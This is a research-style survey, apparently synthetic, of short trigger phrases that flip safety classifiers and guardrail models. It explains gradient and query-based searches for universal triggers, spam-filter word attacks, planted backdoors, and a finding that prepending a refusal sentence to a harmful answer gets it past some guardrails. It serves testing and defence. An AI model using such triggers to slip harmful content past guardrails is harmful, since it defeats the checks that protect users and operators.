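# Short trigger phrases that flip safety classifiers and safety-tuned assistants

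## What a safety classifier does and what counts as a trigger

A safety classifier is a computer model that labels text, usually as "safe" or "unsafe". Companies that run chat assistants use safety classifiers to stop requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon, and to catch harmful answers before a user sees them. A classifier that runs as a separate model beside the assistant is called a guardrail model. Most assistants are also safety-tuned, which means their developers train them to refuse harmful requests.

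With both kinds of protection, adding a word or a few stray characters to a request sometimes reverses the outcome, even though the request still asks for the same thing. A harmful prompt then passes as safe, or the guardrail blocks a harmless one. The added text is called a trigger.

### Before and after the assistant

A guardrail model can check the user's prompt before the assistant receives it (input filtering), the assistant's answer before the user receives it (output filtering), or both. According to NVIDIA, which hosts Meta's guardrail model Llama Guard 4, input filtering catches unsafe content early, while output filtering gives the assistant a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely and blocks the answer only if it is itself unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate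 more.

The two checks work on different text. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* contains the list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message from one party. It must leave out the assistant's answer when checking the user's prompt, but must include the prompt as context when checking the answer. A trigger that a user types into a prompt therefore also reaches the output filter, even though that filter labels only the answer.

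### Tokens, scores and margins

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, a rare word is often several, and a punctuation mark may be its own token. A three-token trigger can therefore be three common words, one rare word, or a run of symbols.

A classifier uses the tokens to compute a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the text is unsafe. The operator sets a threshold, and any text that scores at or above it counts as unsafe. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation of a small classifier that detects attacks on assistants, gives two examples. A plain greeting scores 0.001, and a prompt that tells the assistant to disregard its instructions and help with something unsafe scores 1.000.

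The margin is the distance between a prompt's score and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a harmful prompt scores 0.93, the margin is 0.43, and an added phrase has to lower the score by more than that to change the label. For a harmful prompt that scores 0.55, a drop of 0.06 is enough. The same phrase can therefore change one prompt's label but not another's, even if it lowers both scores by about the same amount.

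Differences in margin are hard to see in scores near 0 or 1. Two prompts that score 0.9996 and 0.99999 both show 1.000 when rounded to three decimal places. Their log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, are 7.8 and 11.5, and the threshold of 0.5 is zero on the same scale. Researchers should record log-odds, or at least keep all the decimals, to see which prompts are close to flipping.

Where to set the threshold is a policy choice. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a guardrail model with a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The team compared the modes by F1 score, a figure from 0 to 100 that combines how much harmful text a model catches with how often its warnings are right. On Aegis, a public test set of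 prompts, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another public test set, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets had used different standards for what counts as harmful. A tester looking for triggers has to fix the mode and threshold first, because changing either can also flip the classifier's verdict.

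### Three designs

The smallest guardrails are encoder classifiers, which process a whole text at once and output a probability for each label instead of generating text. Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to *Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, the score is the probability of the label "malicious", and the verdict is the more probable of the two labels, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The model accepts up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. If the segments do not overlap, a trigger in one cannot change the score of another.

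Larger guardrails are language models that write their verdict as text. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates. It also provides a score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for an earlier version, explains that the probability of the first token is used as the probability of "unsafe", and that the operator can apply a threshold to it. IBM's Granite Guardian models answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text meets a given risk criterion, and can first write out some reasoning. One variant of Qwen3Guard adds a component that labels each token of an answer as the assistant writes it.

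These models differ in whether they are given the policy or have to infer it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a traditional classifier never sees the rules it applies, but infers them from thousands of examples that people labelled according to those rules. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive a written policy along with the text and reason about how the policy applies. The announcement does not test whether this makes them harder to flip, but it reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In some domains, OpenAI also runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the text it selects to the slower reasoning model. A trigger that stops the small classifier from selecting a harmful text would therefore also keep that text from reaching the reasoning model.

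A guardrail that writes text can also fail to give a verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts and found two that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a label. Test software needs to record these cases separately, since counting them as "safe" or "unsafe" would distort the results.

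In the remaining design, the assistant itself is trained to refuse unsafe requests. It produces no separate safety label and has no threshold to set, so a person or another model has to read each answer to judge whether the assistant refused, complied, or gave half an answer with a warning. The assistant may also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so comparing a single answer before and after adding a phrase is weak evidence that the phrase had an effect.

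### Guardrail models in use in late 2026

Several developers publish guardrail models that anyone can download. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as the current version of Granite Guardian. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* documents a small model that checks text and images. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

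| Family | Developer | Parameters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | "safe" or "unsafe", with categories |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | 22 or 86 million | "benign" or "malicious", for prompts only |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | several sizes | "yes" or "no" for each criterion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | separate labels for prompt and answer |
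| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | follows the operator's written policy |

Researchers also often test ShieldGemma, from Google, and WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI. Older versions matter too, because operators do not always upgrade. Meta's Llama Guard series made up 87% of guardrail downloads from Hugging Face, the main public store of models, in February 2025, according to *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025).

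### A definition of a trigger

Write x for the original text, t for the added text, and x + t for the two together, wherever in x the addition goes. Write f for the classifier's label and y for the correct label under the policy in force. Then t is a trigger for x if

- f(x) = y(x), so the classifier is right without the addition;
- f(x + t) ≠ y(x + t), so it is wrong with the addition;
- x + t means the same as x, and so y(x + t) = y(x).

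For a safety-tuned assistant, f is the behaviour, refusing or complying, and the rest carries over.

The condition about meaning is the hardest to apply. A string of random symbols at the end of a prompt clearly meets it, and a polite word nearly always does. But a phrase stating that the user is a nurse, or that the text is for a novel, can change the correct label, so a classifier that changes its label in response may be working properly. There is no formula for deciding this, so a person has to compare x with x + t under the written policy and judge whether the correct label could reasonably differ.

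The definition also excludes some related faults. Bassani and Sanchez separate mutations, such as typos, ciphers and words with the vowels missing, from attacks that add something to the prompt. A typo alters x itself, so it is not a trigger. A page-long role-play story wrapped around a request is not a trigger either, because it is not short and often changes what the user is asking for.

Borderline texts also cause trouble, because a flip is only meaningful when the text has a correct label. One remedy is to test on clear cases, as Bassani and Sanchez did with 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones as a control. They warned that models may do worse on more deceptive prompts. Clear cases tend to have large margins, so testing only on them will probably understate how often a trigger works on subtler text.

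### Counting flips

A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier passes as safe, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. The flip rate is the share of correctly labelled inputs whose label becomes wrong when the tester adds the trigger. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Trigger A pushes scores towards "safe" and trigger B towards "unsafe".

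| | No trigger | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives, of 100 harmful prompts | 10 | 37 | 4 |
| False positives, of 100 harmless prompts | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Flips among the 90 harmful prompts first labelled correctly | – | 27 (30%) | 0 |
| Flips among the 95 harmless prompts first labelled correctly | – | 0 | 19 (20%) |

Trigger A lowers the false positive rate from 5% to 1%, so anyone who tested it only on harmless prompts would conclude that it helps. The flip rate also differs from the change in the error rate. If a phrase flips nine of the 90 correct labels for harmful prompts and corrects nine of the ten wrong ones, the false negative rate stays at 10%. The phrase seems to have no effect, although one in ten correct labels has changed. Detecting this requires comparing each prompt's labels with and without the phrase.

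The column without a trigger matters because guardrails make many mistakes even when no trigger is present. On Meta's own test of English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones, according to the page that NVIDIA hosts. NVIDIA measured its Nemotron model's false positive rate on three general test sets, which it assumed were entirely harmless, and got 0.1%, 2.3% and 5.8%. The baseline therefore depends a good deal on the kind of harmless text the tester picks.

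### Reach, origin and access

Triggers differ in how many inputs they work on. A fitted trigger works only on the prompt it was found for, while a universal trigger works on many prompts, including ones not used in the search. There is no sharp line between the two, but their success rates are measured differently. For a universal trigger, the tester adds one fixed string to every prompt and reports the flip rate. For fitted triggers, the tester usually reports the share of prompts for which the search found any string that worked, which will be higher. In Bassani and Sanchez's typo tests, for example, no single kind of typo made Llama Guard 3 8B miss more than 13% of the unsafe prompts, but choosing the best kind for each prompt raised that to 20%.

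Triggers also differ in origin. A planted trigger, or backdoor, exists because someone tampered with the model's training, for instance by adding harmful examples that all contained a certain phrase and were labeled "safe". An emergent trigger arises from ordinary training, typically because the model has learned a shortcut, a surface feature that correlated with a label in the training data but wasn't the reason for it. The two can look identical in a single test, but the difference matters when deciding how to respond, because a planted trigger means that someone had access to the data or the model and may have made other changes.

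The last difference is how someone found the trigger. A person who has the model's weights can calculate how each possible change of token would move the score, and let a program follow the most promising changes. A person who can only send queries has to try strings and watch the result. Each attempt teaches them more if the service returns a score and not just a label. Every family in the table of guardrail models can be downloaded, so an operator who uses one unchanged should assume that outsiders can search it with full access. The level of access only limits the search, because anyone can type the string once somebody has found it.

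### Why a flipped guardrail is not yet a harmful answer

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the input filter misses the prompt, the assistant complies, and the output filter, if there is one, misses the answer. The chance of this is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. With trigger A, the input filter misses 37% of harmful prompts. If the assistant complies with 10% of those and the output filter misses 30% of the resulting answers, about 1.1% of the harmful prompts lead to a harmful answer reaching the user.

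That arithmetic is reliable only if the tester measures its last two numbers with the trigger in place, because the assistant receives the same string as the input filter, and the output filter may receive it as context. If the trigger raised the assistant's compliance to 50% and the output filter's miss rate to 60%, the result would be 11%, ten times as high. Related models could plausibly share some weaknesses. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of the assistants it is meant to protect, but that relationship alone does not show that one string will flip both.

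If a trigger makes the input filter flag a harmless prompt and the operator blocks whatever the filter flags, the assistant never receives the prompt, and no later layer can correct the mistake.

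## Why a few tokens can outweigh the rest of a prompt

A classifier learns from its training examples which words tend to go with which label. If an innocent word appears almost only in harmless examples, the classifier can treat it as strong evidence that a text is harmless. This imbalance is the best-supported explanation for emergent triggers in classifiers, though small effects that add up, thin decision margins and rarely trained tokens may also contribute.

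### One word in a naive Bayes filter

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a naive Bayes filter, a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. The weight of a word w is

ln( P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless) ).

The log-odds of "harmful" are the sum of these weights plus a constant for how common harmful texts are overall. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class.

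Suppose a word occurs in 200 of 10,000 harmless training texts and in 2 of 10,000 harmful ones. The ratio is 100 to 1, so the word's weight is −ln(100) = −4.6. A prompt with log-odds of +3 has a 95% probability of being harmful. Adding the word lowers the log-odds to −1.6, a probability of 17%, so at a threshold of 0.5 the label flips from harmful to harmless.

The word rarely helps classify ordinary texts, because 98% of the harmless ones don't contain it. But when it does occur, it subtracts 4.6 regardless of what else the prompt contains. That stops being reasonable once people can add the word to harmful prompts at will, because it may no longer appear in the same proportions as in training.

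The flip depends on very few examples. If the word had occurred in 20 harmful texts instead of 2, a difference of 18 texts out of 20,000, its weight would be −2.3 and the prompt would still be classified as harmful, with a score of +0.7, or a probability of 67%.

### The spam filters of 2004

Email filters of this kind were common by 2003. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) described two ways to get past them: adding more words typical of legitimate mail, or using fewer words typical of spam. Several people tested the first method over the next two years.

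A few specific words could get spam past a filter, but random guessing rarely found them. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes a 2004 test in which he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then recorded which messages arrived, and after sending 10,000 to one user, he had identified a small set of words that could get spam past the filter.

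Common words did better in another 2004 experiment. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added words to one very short spam message, making 1,000 variants for each number of words added. SpamBayes, a filter with a middle category for doubtful mail, rated 984 of the variants "unsure" when 50 common English words were added and passed 943 as legitimate when 100 were added. When the words came from a dictionary instead, it passed none of the variants with 100 added words and 858 of those with 400. A second filter, CRM114, passed none in any test, and adding common words tended to raise the spam score it gave.

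Lowd and Meek published the most detailed measurements in 2005, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Like naive Bayes, the maximum entropy filter adds up word weights, but it sets them jointly to predict the labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold, so a word with a weight of −0.1 removes a tenth of that message's margin.

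The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. With the best words they could find, Lowd and Meek needed 29 to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, but only nine for the maximum entropy filter. Yet the maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, where it missed 31% less spam. Accuracy on a normal test set is therefore a poor guide to how easily a few words can flip a classifier.

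Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam on average. Lowd and Meek attribute this to spammers, who had already been padding their messages with random words, making such words more common in spam than in legitimate mail.

Outsiders can also create an imbalance deliberately if a filter learns from the mail it receives. Graham-Cumming reports that Stern, Mason and Shepherd did this in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. In one test, the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% because common words now counted as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming instead tried to dilute the weight of every real spam word by feeding 341,700 junk messages, each containing one made-up word, to a filter that trained on its own verdicts. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.8% to under 97%, which he considered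 too small a gain for so many messages.

### From word weights to neural networks

A neural network has no fixed weight for each word. It turns every token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and processes the embeddings together, so a word's effect depends on its context. A tester who has the model's weights can still estimate that effect. Let L be the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the label the tester is aiming for. Replacing one token with another changes the loss by about

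(e_new − e_old) · ∇L,

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens. The gradient ∇L records how fast the loss changes with each number in e_old, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this estimate to look for universal triggers. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, so that a high-ranking token was likely to work on many of them. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it treats the network as linear around the current token. It would be exact for the log-odds of a naive Bayes filter, but for a neural network it only narrows the choice, so they still had to run the model on the leading candidates.

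One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They used SNLI, a large public set of such pairs, and put a single word in front of the second sentence. On entailment pairs, the accuracy of three models fell from about 90% to between 0.03% and 1.5%, depending on the word and the model. The search for these words used only two of the models, but the third did just as badly. Accuracy fell by 64 to 81 percentage points on average on neutral pairs, but by only 8 to 19 on contradiction pairs.

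These figures are calculated as if the original label still held after a word is added, which is doubtful for some words. "Nobody", one of the strongest, is a negation, so a reader might agree with the model that adding it turns an entailed sentence into a contradiction. Part of the collapse may therefore be sensible behaviour rather than a flip in the strict sense.

To find out why the words worked, Wallace and colleagues compared them with the training data. They ranked every word in SNLI by pointwise mutual information, ln( p(w, label) / (p(w) p(label)) ), which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would predict. The ten words listed as pushing predictions towards "contradiction" were all above the 97th percentile for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. The researchers then chose top-ranked words using only this ranking, without running the search. Three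 of these words each cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

The match was weaker for triggers aimed at "entailment", which also mostly failed. Five of the ten listed words fell below the 85th percentile. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models judge entailment partly by how many words the two sentences share, and a single fixed word can't increase that overlap for every pair.

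Word associations also explained little in a second task, where a model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Each trigger surrounded a false answer with other words. For "where" questions, one model picked the false answer 43% of the time when a search had chosen the surrounding words, 20% when the researchers chose them by association, and 17% when the false answer appeared alone. Imbalance thus accounts well for triggers in a three-way classifier, but a model can have other weaknesses that word counts don't reveal.

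### How special are the optimised words?

In May 2026, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues repeated the attack in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* and compared optimised words with simpler choices. They mainly tested whether models could classify film reviews as positive or negative, but accuracy fell most on SNLI. Adding one word optimised to push entailment pairs towards "contradiction" cut accuracy on those pairs from 0.91 to 0.001, and a word optimised to push them towards "neutral" cut it to 0.00003. The table shows accuracy on SNLI after adding one word.

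| Attempted change | No added word | Optimised | Best of a random sample | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment to contradiction | 0.910 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.051 |
| Entailment to neutral | 0.910 | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 0.196 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 0.881 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.412 |
| Contradiction to entailment | 0.795 | 0.661 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Contradiction to neutral | 0.795 | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.897 |

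For their "random" words, Arockiaraj and colleagues drew words at random and kept the ones that raised the model's error most. They also chose each hand-picked word as the strongest of a few. The results show that anyone who can try many words hardly needs gradients to find an effective one. Estimating how often an arbitrary word works would require an average over unselected words, which the results don't include. The words again did little to lower accuracy on contradiction pairs, and one hand-picked word raised it.

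Three optimised words lowered accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 9%. But the words were harsh criticism, so the altered reviews did contain a negative opinion. Wallace and colleagues had excluded such words from their search, and their three-word trigger lowered accuracy from 86% to 29%, which is a better measure of a trigger's effect on this task.

Arockiaraj and colleagues attribute the weakness to the dataset because retraining on altered reviews reduced it. This result is only weak evidence about the cause, since retraining can also widen margins and expose the model to unfamiliar words.

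### The same imbalance in safety data

Safety datasets contain similar patterns. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) ranked the words in WildGuard's training prompts by their association with each label. The question mark and common question words were among the strongest signs of a "safe" label, because the harmless examples were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly instructions. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this imbalance to synthetic data, which tends to repeat a few sentence structures.

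WildGuard wrongly accepted up to 20 of 683 harmful prompts when up to 100 safe-associated words were appended to them, and NemoGuard, a guardrail from NVIDIA, accepted up to 135. NemoGuard's published accuracy on the same test set suggests it would have missed about 40 without the added words, so the words made it miss roughly 95 more. Both guardrails also increasingly blocked meaningless strings of harmful-associated words, a kind of false positive that the test set NotInject measures.

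The shortcut influences WildGuard's verdicts but doesn't determine them. The harmful prompts in XSTest, a public test set, contain a larger share of safe-associated words (36%) than the harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data (33%). WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to correct for the shortcut. They shuffled each prompt's words to destroy its meaning, ran WildGuard on the shuffled text, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. At full strength, the correction for words associated with harm raised average precision from 69% to 75%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 94% to 86%. These words carry real information about harm, so ignoring them also loses some correct verdicts.

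*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the imbalance explanation on safety classifiers. It examined 21,286 assistant answers to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data. Of these, 10,651 contained a refusal, and all of those were labeled "unharmful". A model trained on this data gets no examples of answers that refuse and then give the harmful content anyway.

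Feng and colleagues created such answers by adding a stock refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful answers and leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. They tried three refusals and three control sentences on each answer. For each kind of sentence, the table gives the share of all 282 answers for which at least one of the three flipped the verdict to "unharmful".

| Guardrail model | Training data | Refusal | Control |
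|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | no refusals labelled harmful | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 0.6% of refusals labelled harmful | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 0.6% of refusals labelled harmful | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
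| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | more varied safe answers | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | more varied safe answers | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught only 67% of the harmful answers to begin with, so its 37.7% means that 56% of the answers it had caught were flipped. The two Nemotron models were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject as well as refusing. Refusals had little more effect on these models than the control sentences did.

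More complete refusals also had a larger effect. On WildGuard, a two-word fragment flipped 4.6% of the answers, the full sentence flipped 21.4%, and a version with an apology flipped 37.7%. The part of the sentence that didn't express a refusal flipped none. WildGuard was therefore reacting to the refusal as a whole, not adding up scores for individual words as a naive Bayes filter would.

These guardrails differ in size, underlying model and training method as well as in data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A direct test would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one would also see correctly labeled examples of refusals followed by harmful content. Feng and colleagues did not run this test. Their evidence is that the audit predicted which phrase would work and which models would be most vulnerable to it. Developers can also introduce new shortcuts when they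 train a model to resist attacks.

Evidence from inside language models is more mixed. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text output. Researchers often measure a probe's quality by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the telltale words were removed. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes were then usually scoring harmless prompts higher than harmful ones.

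*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more encouraging results on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, where its probes clearly did better than the words alone would allow. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Probes seem to pick up some of a prompt's meaning, but how much depends heavily on the test set.

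### Many small effects

A different explanation is that embeddings have so many dimensions that tiny changes to each can add up to a large effect. Suppose an embedding has 4,096 numbers and a new token changes each of them enough to move the log-odds by 0.001. If all the changes move the log-odds in the same direction, the total is 4.1, nearly as much as the word in the naive Bayes example. If the directions are random, the changes largely cancel, and the typical total is √4,096 × 0.001 = 0.064. On this view, a search finds triggers by finding the rare combinations in which the changes add up.

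But with text, a searcher can only choose among tokens that exist. In the same simple model, the best of 100,000 random tokens would move the log-odds by about 0.28, so flipping a prompt at +3 would take more than ten such tokens. Real networks are not this simple, but the calculation suggests that when a single word flips nearly every input, something else, such as training data, has to line up the effects.

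Imbalance itself can also produce small effects. The long word lists that got past spam filters and the 100 words that Tasawong and colleagues appended both work by adding up many weak associations.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one classifier on the original data and another on data in which no word predicts the label, then run the same trigger search on both. If imbalance is the main cause, the triggers for the second classifier should be much weaker. Wallace and colleagues' ranking is a version of this test that requires less work, and its results on SNLI supported the imbalance explanation. In their studies of safety data, neither Tasawong and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues ran the full test. Both began with words or phrases they already knew to be associated with a label, so their results can't show whether an open search would find strong triggers with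 no such association.

### Thin margins

A phrase may also flip a prompt because the prompt was already close to the threshold. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, found a hint of this when he repeated Wittel and Wu's SpamBayes experiment with a message whose spam score started at 0.93 instead of 1.0. Adding ten common words moved 858 of 1,000 variants to "unsure", whereas Wittel and Wu's filter had still rated all 1,000 as spam. With 100 words, however, fewer variants passed as legitimate in Meyer's test (781) than in Wittel and Wu's (943). Meyer had also trained the filter differently, so the starting score may not be the only reason the results differed.

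Control sentences help distinguish flips caused by thin margins from flips caused by imbalance. If an answer is close to the threshold, many kinds of added text should be able to flip it, whereas a shortcut should respond only to the associated phrase. Feng and colleagues compared trigger phrases with control sentences on safety classifiers. For WildGuard, the trigger phrases flipped 37.7% of answers and the control sentences 0.7%, which points strongly to a shortcut. For the Nemotron models, the two rates are so close that thin margins could explain most of the flips. The GuardReasoner models fall in between.

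The comparison would be stronger if Feng and colleagues had reported scores as well as changed labels. Labels alone don't show how far each sentence moved the log-odds or how close the answers had been to the threshold. With scores, researchers could plot the shift against the starting margin to see whether a phrase has a large effect on every answer or only flips those that were already near the threshold.

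The same uncertainty affects another of their results. Disabling 0.7% to 8.6% of a guardrail's internal components reduced the average flip rate across seven models from 16.4% to 3.4%, which suggests that the shortcut depends on a limited part of the network. But six of the seven models also caught more harmful answers after the change, even on answers with no added refusal. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the published figures imply that precision fell from about 70% to 57%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general shift towards labelling answers harmful, which would widen the margin on every harmful answer.

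A wide margin may not protect much if scores can jump. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared LLaDA-Guard, a guardrail that scores how well a whole text fits each class, with the usual guardrails, which predict a verdict token. The usual guardrails often went from a low score to near-certain "unsafe" as soon as a short suggestive fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually. The experiment covers only jumps towards "unsafe", and falls towards "safe" may be less steep.

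### Tokens the model has rarely seen

A word that occurs only a few times in training can have an extreme effect because there is little data to determine its weight. A naive Bayes filter adds a small constant to every count to avoid dividing by zero, and 0.1 worked best in Lowd and Meek's tests. With that constant and equal numbers of texts in each class, a word that occurs in ten harmless texts and no harmful ones gets a weight of −ln(10.1 / 0.1), or −4.6. The word in the first example has the same weight, but it occurred 202 times. With a constant of 1, the rarer word's weight would be −2.4. Lowd and Meek found clusters of such words in their naive Bayes filter, all with weights that depended on the constant.

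The reason is slightly different for neural classifiers. Developers turn a language model into a guardrail by training it on safety data. If a token rarely appears in that data, its influence on the verdict depends mostly on what the model learned earlier, for other purposes. The token may have no effect, or it may happen to resemble something the classifier associates with one label.

Wallace and colleagues' results don't rule out imbalance as the explanation, even though a few of their trigger words ranked low for association with the target label. The researchers added 100 to every count before ranking the words. A word that occurred five times, always with "entailment", would have counts of 105, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and would look almost neutral. The ranking therefore can't distinguish a rare word that occurs mostly with one label from a word with no association at all.

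A better test would compare tokens that never occur in the safety training data with common tokens that occur equally often under both labels. Neither group is associated with a label, so if the absent tokens moved the log-odds further, rarity would be the likely reason. Tasawong and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing harmful-associated words with words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The random words did not increase wrongful blocking in the same way. But they didn't sort the random words by how often they occur in the training data, and a random sample could easily miss the few tokens with extreme effects. Rarity can't explain the flips caused by Feng and colleagues' refusals, which consist of common words.

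Running the test properly requires the guardrail's training data, so outsiders can do it for WildGuard, whose data is public, but not for Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard.

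## Measuring how often added tokens hide a harmful prompt

A tester can measure how often added text hides a harmful prompt by running the same harmful prompts with and without the addition and counting the verdicts that change from "unsafe" to "safe". This doesn't require access to the guardrail's training data. Published rates range from almost 0% to 100%, partly because researchers designed their tests differently.

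### Start from prompts the guardrail catches

The test prompts have to break the policy in force, and prompts in published "harmful" datasets don't always do so. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 such prompts from a large comparison of attacks on assistants. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Two were clearly acceptable and seven were borderline.

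The tester then runs every prompt with nothing added and sets aside the ones the guardrail misses, since those need no trigger to hide them. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) did this for five guardrails using public datasets. The table shows the results with nothing added.

| Guardrail model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
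|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 of 600 | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 of 600 | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 of 200 | 43.5% | 12.0% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 of 600 | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 of 600 | 72.0% | 2.8% |

The harmful prompts came from six datasets with different standards, which probably explains part of the high miss rates. A flip rate is still hard to interpret without the classifier's miss rate before the trigger is added. A trigger that flipped every correct verdict of ShieldGemma would raise its miss rate by 28 percentage points, while one that flipped only a third of Qwen3Guard's correct verdicts would raise its miss rate by 30.

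Kanwat counted a prompt as caught if it scored at least 0.5 in this benchmark, or above 0.9 in a smaller experiment. The stricter rule keeps only prompts whose scores must drop a long way to flip, so flips should be rarer. Because gpt-oss-safeguard returned labels without scores, Kanwat ran it three times on each prompt and used the majority label.

The instructions around the prompt also have to stay the same throughout the test. When Young ran guardrails with seven different instruction templates, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy varied from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard 8B's changed by only about one percentage point. A tester who changed ShieldGemma's template partway through could mistake the template's effect for a trigger's.

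### Compare the trigger with harmless filler

Adding almost anything can change some verdicts. In Kanwat's benchmark, harmless text added after the prompt flipped the verdict on up to 41.2% of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 1B had caught. In the smaller experiment, filler flipped none of 75 prompts on Shieldstral. Length alone can also matter. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Overflip* that five of nine small guardrails reversed some verdicts on very long inputs that contained no new words.

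A control should therefore have the same length and position as the trigger. If the tester picked the trigger as the best of 1,000 candidates, the fairest control is the best of 1,000 pieces of filler. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the words with the effect of more tries.

### Fix the access and the search budget

A search that gets more attempts will usually find more flips. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

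1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose those numbers because Huang and colleagues had compared two attacks on an assistant, one with 392 answers per prompt and a success rate of 89%, the other with a single answer and a success rate of 31%. The difference in attempts made it impossible to tell which attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes answers vary a lot. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success.

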